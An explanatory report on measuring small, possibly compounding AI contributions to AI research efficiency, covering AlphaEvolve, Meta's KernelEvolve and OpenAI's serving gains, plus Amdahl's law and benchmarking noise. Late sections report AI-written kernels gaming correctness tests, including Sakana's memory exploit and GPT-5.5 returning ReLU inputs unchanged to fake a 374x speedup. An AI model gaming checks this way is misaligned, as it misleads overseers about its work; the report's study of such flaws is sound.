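# Measuring small, compounding AI contributions to AI research productivity

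## What are small AI contributions to AI research, and what would it mean for them to compound?

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models, found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

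A small AI contribution to AI research is an improvement an AI system makes to some part of the machinery that trains and runs AI systems, making the whole slightly cheaper or faster. Human engineers make such improvements all the time, and a 1% gain is ordinary. Improvements made by AI are interesting because they might compound. A system that improves the process that produces its successors might bring better successors sooner, and they might do the same for theirs. The gain might also end with the initial saving, and nobody can tell from its size alone which will happen.

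### The training stack

The training stack is the hardware, software and data systems that a company uses to train and run its models. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes Google's version layer by layer. In rough outline, a researcher specifies a model and chooses data for it, and software called the data pipeline collects and filters that data and delivers it to the machines. A framework such as JAX or PyTorch translates the researcher's code into a form that the lower layers can optimise, and a compiler turns the result into instructions for a particular type of chip. The chip then runs kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one basic operation, the most important being matrix multiplication.

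Before any of this can start, a scheduler has to assign the job to machines. This is hard because a large training job cannot begin until every chip it requested is available at once, in a suitable physical arrangement, while other jobs of widely varying sizes keep starting and finishing. A running job saves its progress at intervals because a crash wipes out everything since the last save.

Chips can waste time at each of these points. Wongpanich and colleagues capture the waste in three fractions, which they multiply:

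fleet efficiency = scheduling × runtime × program

The scheduling fraction is the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need. The runtime fraction is the share of *that* time in which jobs make progress that they manage to save. The program fraction compares the time the computation would take at the chip's theoretical peak with the time it really takes. Suppose the three stand at 95%, 90% and 50%. The fleet then delivers about 43% of what its chips could do in principle. (Only the first figure has a basis in Google's data, where the scheduling fraction was above 95% for jobs of every size. The other two are invented for the example.)

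Because the fractions multiply, a 1% relative improvement in any of them raises the total by 1%, so a scheduler fix helps as much as a kernel fix of the same proportion. But a fraction already at 95% can rise by at most about 5%, while one at 50% could in theory double.

The fractions also interact. Ordinary processors prepare the data for the AI chips, and if they cannot keep up, the chips have to wait and the job is "host-bound". A faster kernel then only makes the chips wait longer. It raises the program fraction but lowers the runtime fraction, and the job finishes no sooner.

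The training runs that produce named models take a small share of the money AI companies spend on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research work. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. These numbers are rough because they come from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread part of the cost over. More recent spending at Anthropic also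 went more to R&D than to inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D and less than a third for serving customers.

The value of a 1% saving depends on what it is 1% of. At OpenAI in 2024, 1% off the final training runs would have been worth about $5 million, and 1% off all R&D compute about $50 million. An improvement to a kernel used for experiments, final runs and serving customers applies to most of the compute bill, while a trick that suits a single run does not. The bills have also grown. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for the whole of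 2026 at about $50 billion. One percent of either is enough money to make 1% gains worth pursuing, whether or not they compound.

### Four things that people call a speedup

The AlphaEvolve figures are easy to confuse. The 23% is the speedup of one component, the kernel, while the 1% is the end-to-end gain, meaning the saving in the time or cost of a whole training run or service. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of Gemini's training time, in which case even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than that twentieth.

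Google DeepMind also reported that optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This is evidence about a different quantity, researcher uplift, which is the factor by which AI help multiplies what a researcher produces. But it covers only one task, and a person who saves three weeks on kernels may spend most of the year on other things. The announcement gives no figure for the research speedup, the factor by which AI help multiplies a laboratory's overall pace of AI progress.

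People confuse uplift and speedup most often, and the gap between them can be wide. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a 4x productivity figure that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview without making clear what it meant. The figure could mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff worked four times as fast. It could also mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many staff, which is a much smaller gain because extra people working in parallel do not replace speed. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of that work was perhaps worth doing only because AI made it quick.

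Even on the first and strongest reading, a fourfold uplift does not make AI progress four times as fast. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the AI has not given them four times as much of it. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it, "compute without researchers has nothing worth running", and the reverse holds too. Tadepalli and Redwood Research both use a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

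pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With labour at 4 and compute unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of about 2.15. Redwood Research then assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which don't grow when researchers work faster. The research speedup is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible, and the same calculation then gives a speedup of about 1.3 to about 2.1.

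A small efficiency gain enters this formula through the compute term. If a better kernel makes all of a lab's research compute go 1% further, software progress is about 0.45% faster, and only if the lab uses the saved compute to run more experiments.

### Two senses of "compound"

Suppose a company makes eight improvements in a row, each of which lets its machines do 1% more work. Together they let the machines do about 8.3% more work (1.01⁸ ≈ 1.083). People often describe such gains as compounding, and in the arithmetical sense they do compound, because each 1% applies to a total that the earlier improvements have already raised, which adds the 0.3 percentage points beyond 8%.

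The 8.3% total does not show that one gain caused another. Eight engineers working independently could have produced the same total, making the gains in any order. An AI system could also have found all eight gains in one afternoon and then found no more.

Compounding in the stronger sense means feedback, in which one gain makes later gains larger or faster. "Larger" here means larger in percentage terms, since a fixed percentage of a growing total always grows in absolute terms. This is the sense that matters for forecasts, and from here on "compounding" refers only to feedback. Gains that only multiply together each raise efficiency once and don't cause further gains.

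A gain could feed back into research in a few ways. The company could use the saved compute to run experiments that find further savings, but it may use the freed chips to serve customers instead. Engineers whom AI has freed from kernel work could do other work that speeds up research, but that work may lead nowhere. The gain could also produce a more capable model, which then finds improvements that its predecessor missed. But a 1% cut in training time delivers the same model slightly sooner. If the company trains for the full time anyway, it gets a model with 1% more training, which is unlikely to be noticeably better at finding the next kernel improvement.

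AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on, so its output feeds back into its input, but this feedback may be so weak that the effect dies out after a round or two. We can express its strength as a feedback ratio, the further gain in percent that a 1% gain causes in the next round of research.

### Level and pace

A one-off gain raises the level of progress but does not change its pace. If a laboratory's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software and methods that use it) triples every year, an extra 1% brings every later milestone forward by about three days. The eight gains together bring them forward by a little under four weeks, and that lead is the same a decade later. A lasting 8% increase in pace would also put the laboratory about four weeks ahead after one year, but the lead would grow to almost five months after five years and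 continue growing. With strong feedback, the pace itself would keep rising.

One-off gains are harder to tell apart from feedback in practice because a steady stream of them also adds to the pace of progress for as long as it lasts. Ordinary software progress consists largely of such streams, and human engineers have kept them going without anyone speaking of an explosion. If AI systems add eight 1% gains every year, a laboratory progresses faster than it would without them, but there is feedback only if the earlier gains help cause the later ones.

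Forecasters care about feedback because, if it is strong enough, it could lead to the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 would follow from the first machine smarter than humans. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as neither reached nor inevitable. Faster research is a worry even without full autonomy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that they may not speed up along with the research. The same paper says that shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could weaken the feedback.

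Experts disagree about where AI contributions to AI research will lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy specialists repeatedly talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of research, its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond, and bottlenecks are overcome as fast as they appear. In another, automation grows in the same way, but the research yields too little to drive the next round, and capabilities level off. Some participants expected the tasks that AI cannot do to hold back everything else. Others thought that progress would keep requiring new kinds of human work.

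A 1% gain from a rewritten kernel is compatible with all of these. Toner and colleagues warn that even much richer evidence may not decide between them, since each camp can explain results that go against it. An optimist sees kernel optimisation as one more research task that AI can now do. A sceptic answers that it is about the easiest research task to specify and check, since it takes little more than timing the kernel and testing that its output is correct, and that success there implies little about choosing which experiments to run.

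To make progress on the dispute, researchers first have to measure each gain by comparing it with a fair baseline and tracing its effect from the component to the whole run. They also have to decide how much of the gain to credit to AI, since people chose the problem, wrote the test and put the result into use, and might have found the same improvement themselves a month later. Then they have to add up the gains, which may overlap or cancel each other out.

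Feedback is harder to establish than any of these, because it requires knowing whether later gains would have come as soon, and been as large, without the earlier ones. A laboratory that speeds up has usually been buying chips as well. Tadepalli argues that the two go together, since a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to match. Outsiders have little evidence beyond what companies choose to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their compute. The last of these is directly relevant to feedback through saved compute, which can occur only if a company puts the savings back into research.

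## Which gains have AI systems already made to the systems that train and run them?

Google DeepMind's May 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve described four improvements to Google's computing systems, including the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Meta and OpenAI have since published improvements of their own, some with far larger percentages. A large percentage can still be a small saving, depending on what the company compared the new version with and how much of its computing the change affects.

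### How AlphaEvolve searches

A person tells AlphaEvolve what to improve. This means supplying a program that already works, marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and writing an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. The starting program may be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
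2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background material the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model responds with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the database, where later cycles can build on them.

The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that proposed many edits and a stronger one that occasionally proposed better ones. Users can set tests that need little computing to run first, so that only candidates that pass go on to the larger ones, which may take around 100 hours of computing per candidate. The database keeps a variety of programs alongside the best scorers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

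Google DeepMind tested which parts of this design matter by switching them off one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse on both when every attempt started from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts. The team also tried using only a small language model on one of the problems, and results got worse there too. So AlphaEvolve benefits from a better Gemini, at least in mathematics. A feedback loop would also require AlphaEvolve's discoveries to produce a better Gemini.

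The method works only where a program can do the scoring, as it can when the score is a kernel's running time.

### Google's four results

The 23% and 1% figures come from AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a rule for dividing up matrix multiplications. A chip's fastest memory cannot hold two large matrices at once, so the kernel divides them into tiles and works through these in turn. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers can search for the best size again whenever the shape changes, which interrupts research, or write a rule that picks a good size for any shape, which takes a lot of expertise. The rewrite could not make the kernel give wrong answers, because tiling changes only how the chip divides up the work.

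The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve timed candidate rules on half of these shapes, on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), and the team kept the other half to test whether the finished rule worked more generally. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and Google put the new rule into production.

The white paper describes the 1% cut in training time as "corresponding" to the faster kernel. It does not state whether the team timed training runs with and without the new rule or calculated the saving from the kernel's share of training time. Google DeepMind's two accounts also differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved. Both report that the automated experiments took days, but the launch post describes the expert effort they replaced as "weeks" and the white paper describes it as "several months".

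The scheduling result affects far more machines. Each job that Google's scheduler, Borg, places on a machine needs some processor capacity and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle, so the idle processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that ranks the machines with room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. A higher score makes Borg more likely to choose a machine, though the choice also depends on other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. Suppose a job would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory on one machine, but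 10% and 40% on another. The scores are −2.4 and −4.75, so the rule favours the first machine. On the second, the job would use up memory much faster than processor capacity, which can leave processors stranded.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results, with the rule recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's launch post.

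This is the best supported of AlphaEvolve's figures, because it comes from measurements of the real system after the change. Google DeepMind writes that the rule "continuously recovers" 0.7%, which means that this much extra capacity is available at any moment, not that the rule adds a further 0.7% every year. The rule also covers ordinary processors and memory, and Google's data centres do a great deal besides AI, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the recovered capacity goes to AI research.

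AlphaEvolve's largest percentage gain from 2025, a 32% speedup of an attention kernel ("up to" 32.5% in the launch post), has a much narrower scope. Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others around it. Google's compiler had already heavily optimised the code for it, and AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output directly, for one configuration of a model that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). AlphaEvolve also made the steps that prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs 15% faster. To check that the edits had not broken the calculation, the team compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google DeepMind gives no end-to-end gain for the model and does not state that the new code was deployed.

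The fourth result is a change to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU. AlphaEvolve found that some bits in the circuit were unnecessary, the chip's designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. According to the white paper, software tools that run later in the design process independently found the same redundancy. The finished chip would therefore probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind left the tools' finding out of the launch post, and neither the post nor the paper gives a figure for any saving in chip area or power.

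The white paper calls the gains "moderate" and says they take months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. As a next step, it suggests training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which might strengthen the feedback.

### What Google added in 2026

Google DeepMind reported in an update that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also taken two days to find better cache replacement policies (the rules that decide which data to drop when fast storage is full), where earlier efforts had taken people months. It improved the rules for reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's database system, so that Spanner writes 20% less to storage for each request. AlphaEvolve also provided ideas for compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage.

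This list shows that Google found more uses for AlphaEvolve, but not that AlphaEvolve's effect on AI training grew. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time and no total for the computing power saved across Google. For the cache result, Google reports a saving in engineering time but not how much better the new policies are. The Spanner and compiler results are savings in storage, which accounts for an unknown part of the cost of AI research. If AlphaEvolve had taken another 1% off Gemini's training time, the update would have been a natural place to announce it, though Google may have commercial reasons not to.

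Some of Google's customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made some of its models train and run about four times as fast. Gemini's training code was probably already more efficient than these companies' code.

Outsiders could not try AlphaEvolve when it launched, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for some Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced the general release to all of them in July 2026. Customers can now test the method on their own code, but they still cannot check Google's internal figures.

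### Meta's kernels for advertising models

Meta chooses adverts with hundreds of different models, which run on several kinds of chip. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), by Meta's KernelEvolve Team, each combination of chip, model design and operation may need its own kernel, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune one for a single kind of chip. The paper's system, also called KernelEvolve, automates this work with a search much like AlphaEvolve's. It scores each candidate kernel by dividing the running time of the standard version, compiled with PyTorch, by the candidate's running time. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero. KernelEvolve can also look up chip manuals as it works, which lets language models write code for Meta's in-house MTIA chips even though no public model was trained on such code.

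Individual kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as their PyTorch baselines. PyTorch has to handle every kind of model, so a human expert given a few weeks might have written faster kernels too.

Meta's figures for whole models are more informative. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, reports that the ads model Andromeda could handle over 60% more requests on the same NVIDIA GPUs, and that another ads model trained over 25% faster on MTIA chips. Meta measured KernelEvolve's gain on Andromeda against a baseline that already used an optimising compiler and NVIDIA's own kernels. A 60% increase in throughput reduces machine time per request by about 38%, and a 25% increase in training speed reduces machine time per training run by 20%.

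KernelEvolve saved much more than the 1% AlphaEvolve took off Gemini's training time, probably partly because Gemini's training relies heavily on matrix multiplication, which engineers across the industry have been tuning for years. Ads models use many unusual operations that the chip makers' libraries don't cover, and Meta has too many kernels for its experts to tune by hand. The scope also differs, since each of Meta's figures applies to one model out of hundreds.

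These savings do little to directly benefit the AI that produced them. KernelEvolve uses language models including Anthropic's Claude 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's own Llama and CWM to write its code, but the models that now run faster choose adverts. One small exception is a set of kernels the paper reports for one version of Llama, including an attention kernel 4.6 times as fast as its baseline.

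Meta describes a feedback loop within the tool. KernelEvolve saves the strategies that worked and reuses them in later searches. Meta also uses the records of past searches to train smaller models, which should find good kernels in fewer steps and produce better records to train on. Meta calls this a "compounding flywheel", and such gains would compound in the strict sense. But the post has no data on whether searches have become shorter, or gains larger, since Meta started using the system.

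KernelEvolve is part of a larger system that also designs and runs training experiments. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that this system doubled average model accuracy over a baseline across six ads models in its first production use. That would be an improvement in the models themselves, whereas KernelEvolve makes existing models more efficient to train and run.

### OpenAI's models and their own servers

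OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, find the cause of low cache hit rates, and adjust the number of GPUs as traffic changed. OpenAI did not attribute a specific efficiency gain to any of these uses. The announcement also says the model ran 25% faster for users, but it credits infrastructure improvements and does not say that the model made them.

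*Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, made the company's servers generate text over 20% faster. A GPU that serves a language model has to divide incoming requests among its computing cores, and OpenAI's software had always divided them into a fixed number of chunks, whatever the traffic. Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the division to the requests. A fixed number of chunks is a simple baseline, and an engineer with time to study the same traffic would probably have improved on it too.

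OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had trained to write GPU kernels, rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve it. This and the model's other kernel work cut the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also built tools to check that the new kernels calculate correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once. This is faster than producing the words one by one. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model's design, then launched and monitored the new version's training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This made text generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI adds that better load balancing "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number.

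OpenAI writes that these wins "compound", but only in the sense that the separate gains multiply together. The post gives no evidence that the faster kernels helped GPT-5.6 Sol find the better draft model. They could have in principle, but OpenAI emphasises passing the savings on to users through cheaper and more widely available models.

These gains are also all in serving, and OpenAI has published much less about training. Besides the debugging of GPT-5.3-Codex's training run, it said in September 2026 that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such supervision may save researchers' time or prevent expensive failures, but OpenAI gave no estimate of either.

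### Data pipelines

The evidence on data pipelines is thin. The closest to a measured case is a group of KernelEvolve's kernels that prepare data for Meta's ads models, for example by converting raw identifiers into a form the model can use or by shortening a user's history. *KernelEvolve* reports speedups of 4.1, 9.3 and 9.8 times for three of them. Each operation involves little arithmetic, but Meta's ads models use more than 200 such operations, and a single one without a suitable kernel can stop a whole model from running on a new chip. Meta then has to prepare the data on separate machines and send it over the network. For one model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. The speedup figures don't include the benefit of avoiding such delays, though a missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one.

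But these kernels prepare data for ads models, mostly while the models are choosing adverts, whereas a language model's data pipeline processes enormous amounts of training text. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex helped a data scientist build "new data pipelines" for analysing test results rather than preparing training data. Google DeepMind's 2026 update lists synthetic data among the areas where AlphaEvolve has contributed, but gives no figure. None of the three companies reports that AI made a language model's training data cheaper to prepare or faster to deliver.

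### Failures, and gains that wear off

Companies rarely publish the attempts that fail. In mathematics, Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%, so readers can see how often it fell short. But for Google's own infrastructure, the white paper describes four problems and four improvements, and does not disclose how many other components the team tried. Meta's paper gives a success rate of 100% on a public set of 250 kernel problems, but Meta has published end-to-end gains for only two ads models. OpenAI's posts describe only changes that worked.

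All three companies have reasons to publish their most favorable results. OpenAI's figures appeared in posts that promote its models, and Google sells access to AlphaEvolve. The published cases are good evidence that AI can make gains of this size in production systems, but poor evidence of how often it does so or what a typical attempt yields once failures and search costs are counted.

Gains can also wear off as hardware and workloads change. New generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months and invalidate existing kernel optimisations, according to *KernelEvolve*, and Meta plans four generations of MTIA chips within two years. A scheduling rule may also become less effective as the mix of jobs changes. Part of what AI contributes each year may therefore only maintain efficiency by replacing gains that have expired.

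Companies seldom report whether a gain has lasted. In December 2025 Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures that Google DeepMind had given in May, with no sign that anyone had measured them again. The table lists the main cases, and its last column records whether the company has published a check that the gain lasted. All the cases come from three American companies, so the table does not show what Chinese laboratories have achieved.

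| Component | Baseline | Reported gain | Scope | Measured by | Deployed? | Checked that it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for splitting matrix multiplications | Experts' rule | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Gemini training | Google DeepMind | Yes | No |
| Data-centre scheduling rule | Rule then in production | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google's whole fleet | Google DeepMind | Yes | Partly: measured after rollout, in use for over a year |
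| Attention kernel | Compiler-optimised code | 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | One model configuration on GPUs | Google DeepMind | Not stated | No |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Highly optimised design | No figure | One circuit | No measured saving | In an upcoming chip in 2025 | No |
| Cache replacement policies | Not stated | Two days' work instead of months | Not stated | Google DeepMind | Not stated | No |
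| Spanner storage rules | Not stated | 20% less written per request | Database system | Google DeepMind | Implied | No |
| Compiler changes | Not stated | Software takes nearly 9% less storage | Not stated | Google DeepMind | Not stated | No |
| Kernels for the Andromeda ads model | Optimising compiler and chip maker's kernels | Over 60% more throughput | One model, serving | Meta | Yes | No |
| Kernels for an ads model on MTIA chips | Not stated | Over 25% more throughput | One model, training | Meta | Yes | No |
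| Data-preparation kernels | PyTorch | 4.1 to 9.8 times as fast | Three operations | *KernelEvolve* | System in production, each kernel not stated | No |
| Division of requests within a GPU | Fixed number of chunks | Text generation over 20% faster | Serving | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Kernels for GPT-5.6 | Earlier production kernels | Serving cost down 20% | Serving | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Draft model for GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier draft model | Text generation over 15% more efficient | Serving | OpenAI | Implied | No |

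## How is the gain from one change measured, from the component to the whole training run?

Speeding up a component cannot save more time than the component used to take. The formula for the saving is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Suppose a component takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast. It now takes f/s, and everything else takes as long as before, so

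share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

A component that takes 10% of the time and becomes twice as fast therefore saves 5%.

### What the Gemini figures imply

Google DeepMind did not publish the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but we can estimate it with Amdahl's law. If "23% faster" means a speedup s of 1.23, the kernel's own time fell by 1 − 1/s, or 18.7%, and a 1% saving in total training time implies that the kernel took about 5.3% of that total. If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share was about 4.3%.

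On the first reading, the improved kernel takes about 4.4% of the new, slightly shorter training time, so further work on it can't save more than that. Saving another 1% would require making the improved kernel about 30% faster, and saving 4% would require making it 11 times as fast. A second 23% speedup would save only 0.8% and a third 0.7%, because the kernel's share shrinks each time. To keep cutting training time by 1% at a time, AlphaEvolve would soon have to improve other components.

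The 5.3% is a rough estimate. Google DeepMind's 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average, and the white paper does not explain how the team weighted it. If the kernel spent 90% of its time on one matrix shape, where the new rule made it 6% faster, and 10% on another, where it became 40% faster, the simple average would be 23%, but the kernel as a whole would be only about 9% faster. And if the team calculated the 1% from the kernel's share, working backwards just recovers the share they started with.

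The law also assumes that components run one after another and don't affect each other. In a real training run, chips often calculate while data is moving between them, and a faster calculation saves no time if the data arrives last. The law can also underestimate a gain. *Performance Tip of the Week #95* (Kennelly, 2025) describes a change to a data structure at Google that made one type of query 5–7% faster. Other queries on the same servers also got a little faster, though their code hadn't changed, because the new structure put less pressure on the memory they all shared.

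### Faster than what?

The value of s depends on the baseline. Suppose an operation takes 10 milliseconds in plain PyTorch code, 4 after a compiler has optimised it, and 3 in an expert's hand-tuned version. An AI-written kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds is 4 times as fast as the plain code, 1.6 times as fast as the compiled code and 1.2 times as fast as the expert's version. To find the compute saved, a laboratory has to compare the kernel with the version it would otherwise have run. AlphaEvolve's 23% is a gain over a rule written by Google's experts, so it is more impressive than many larger figures measured against untuned code.

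One setting in the baseline can turn an apparent gain into a loss. KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel problems, compares each AI-written kernel with PyTorch running at full 32-bit precision. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and a programmer can switch them on with one line of code. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched them on for the baseline, made the correctness tests stricter and rescored seven AI models. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell from an average speedup of 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch. On problems that chain several operations together, changing the baseline alone lowered its score from 1.67 to 0.88.

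GPT-5.5's kernels could still be useful, because they beat the faster baseline on about half the problems and an engineer would keep only those. AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve also make progress by timing their code and improving it, whereas the test gave each model five separate attempts with no chance to do this.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which most speed tests ignore. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak GPU memory use than PyTorch. Such a kernel can look good when it runs alone but make a large training job run out of memory.

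### Sakana AI's false speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The speedups it reported for whole models were mostly far lower, such as 1.24 and 1.4 times for two image-recognition networks.

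Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm the speedups. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed that some kernels were bogus. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised, tightened its tests and began revising the paper.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this kind, in which the kernel does nothing. The test program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer from the PyTorch version, so the kernel passes. It is also extremely fast because it does no work.

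In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they removed the problems with known loopholes, the average was 1.49. Some kernels had reached speedups of 50 to 120 times through loopholes. On a new set of problems designed to be harder to cheat on, the system still found real improvements, with speedups of up to 2.5 times over ordinary PyTorch.

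Researchers have since added safeguards. Lange and colleagues test each kernel on varied inputs and starting conditions and time it in more than one way. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, uses strict rules to reject code that merely copies the reference version. Zhang and colleagues run hidden tests that triple the inputs, shrink them a hundredfold or reverse their signs.

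The hidden tests showed that GPT-5.5 had cheated on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned it unchanged. The standard test measured a speedup of 374 times for this kernel. An engineer could have rejected that figure without running a test, because ReLU spends most of its time reading numbers from memory and writing them back, and no rewrite of the code can make that hundreds of times faster.

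A kernel that does nothing would quickly ruin a real model, so this sort of false speedup is unlikely among the gains that Google, Meta and OpenAI have put into production. Ordinary measurement error is a bigger worry, since many of those gains are small.

### Finding 1% in the noise

The running time of the same code varies from run to run, even on the same chip. *PRISM* (2025) reports that the time for an identical matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one GPU, varied by between 1% and 6.5%. The variation is larger between different GPUs of the same type. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) summarises measurements on five large clusters, where performance varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%.

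A slow GPU tends to stay slow, so engineers can remove much of this variation by running both versions on the same machine in random order. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) notes that this makes differences of 10% or less detectable even in noisy cloud data centres. This method doesn't remove disturbances that come and go between runs. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes AI agents that submitted each new kernel and the current best one together to a shared testing service. The two jobs ran at the same time in only 35% of the pairs the researchers could check, and the noise in one was unrelated to the noise in the other. Repeated runs of the same unchanged code typically differed by 0.5% for one kernel and 8.5% for another.

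Noise is especially troublesome when an AI system tries many candidates and keeps the fastest. If 1,000 candidates are all exactly as fast as the original, and each timing has random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the luckiest candidate will look about 6% faster. Timing the winner again and ignoring the score that got it selected corrects for this. Google DeepMind did so when it tested the finished tiling rule on unseen matrix shapes.

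A component can also behave differently inside a real training run. *NIXT* (2026) measures an operation in which GPUs exchange data, both alone and during the training of a large model on 2,048 GPUs. The average speeds were within 4% of each other, but the spread around the average was 7% in isolation and 34% in training. GPUs often have to wait for the slowest exchange to finish, so an isolated test can match the average speed in training and still give a wrong estimate of how long a training step takes.

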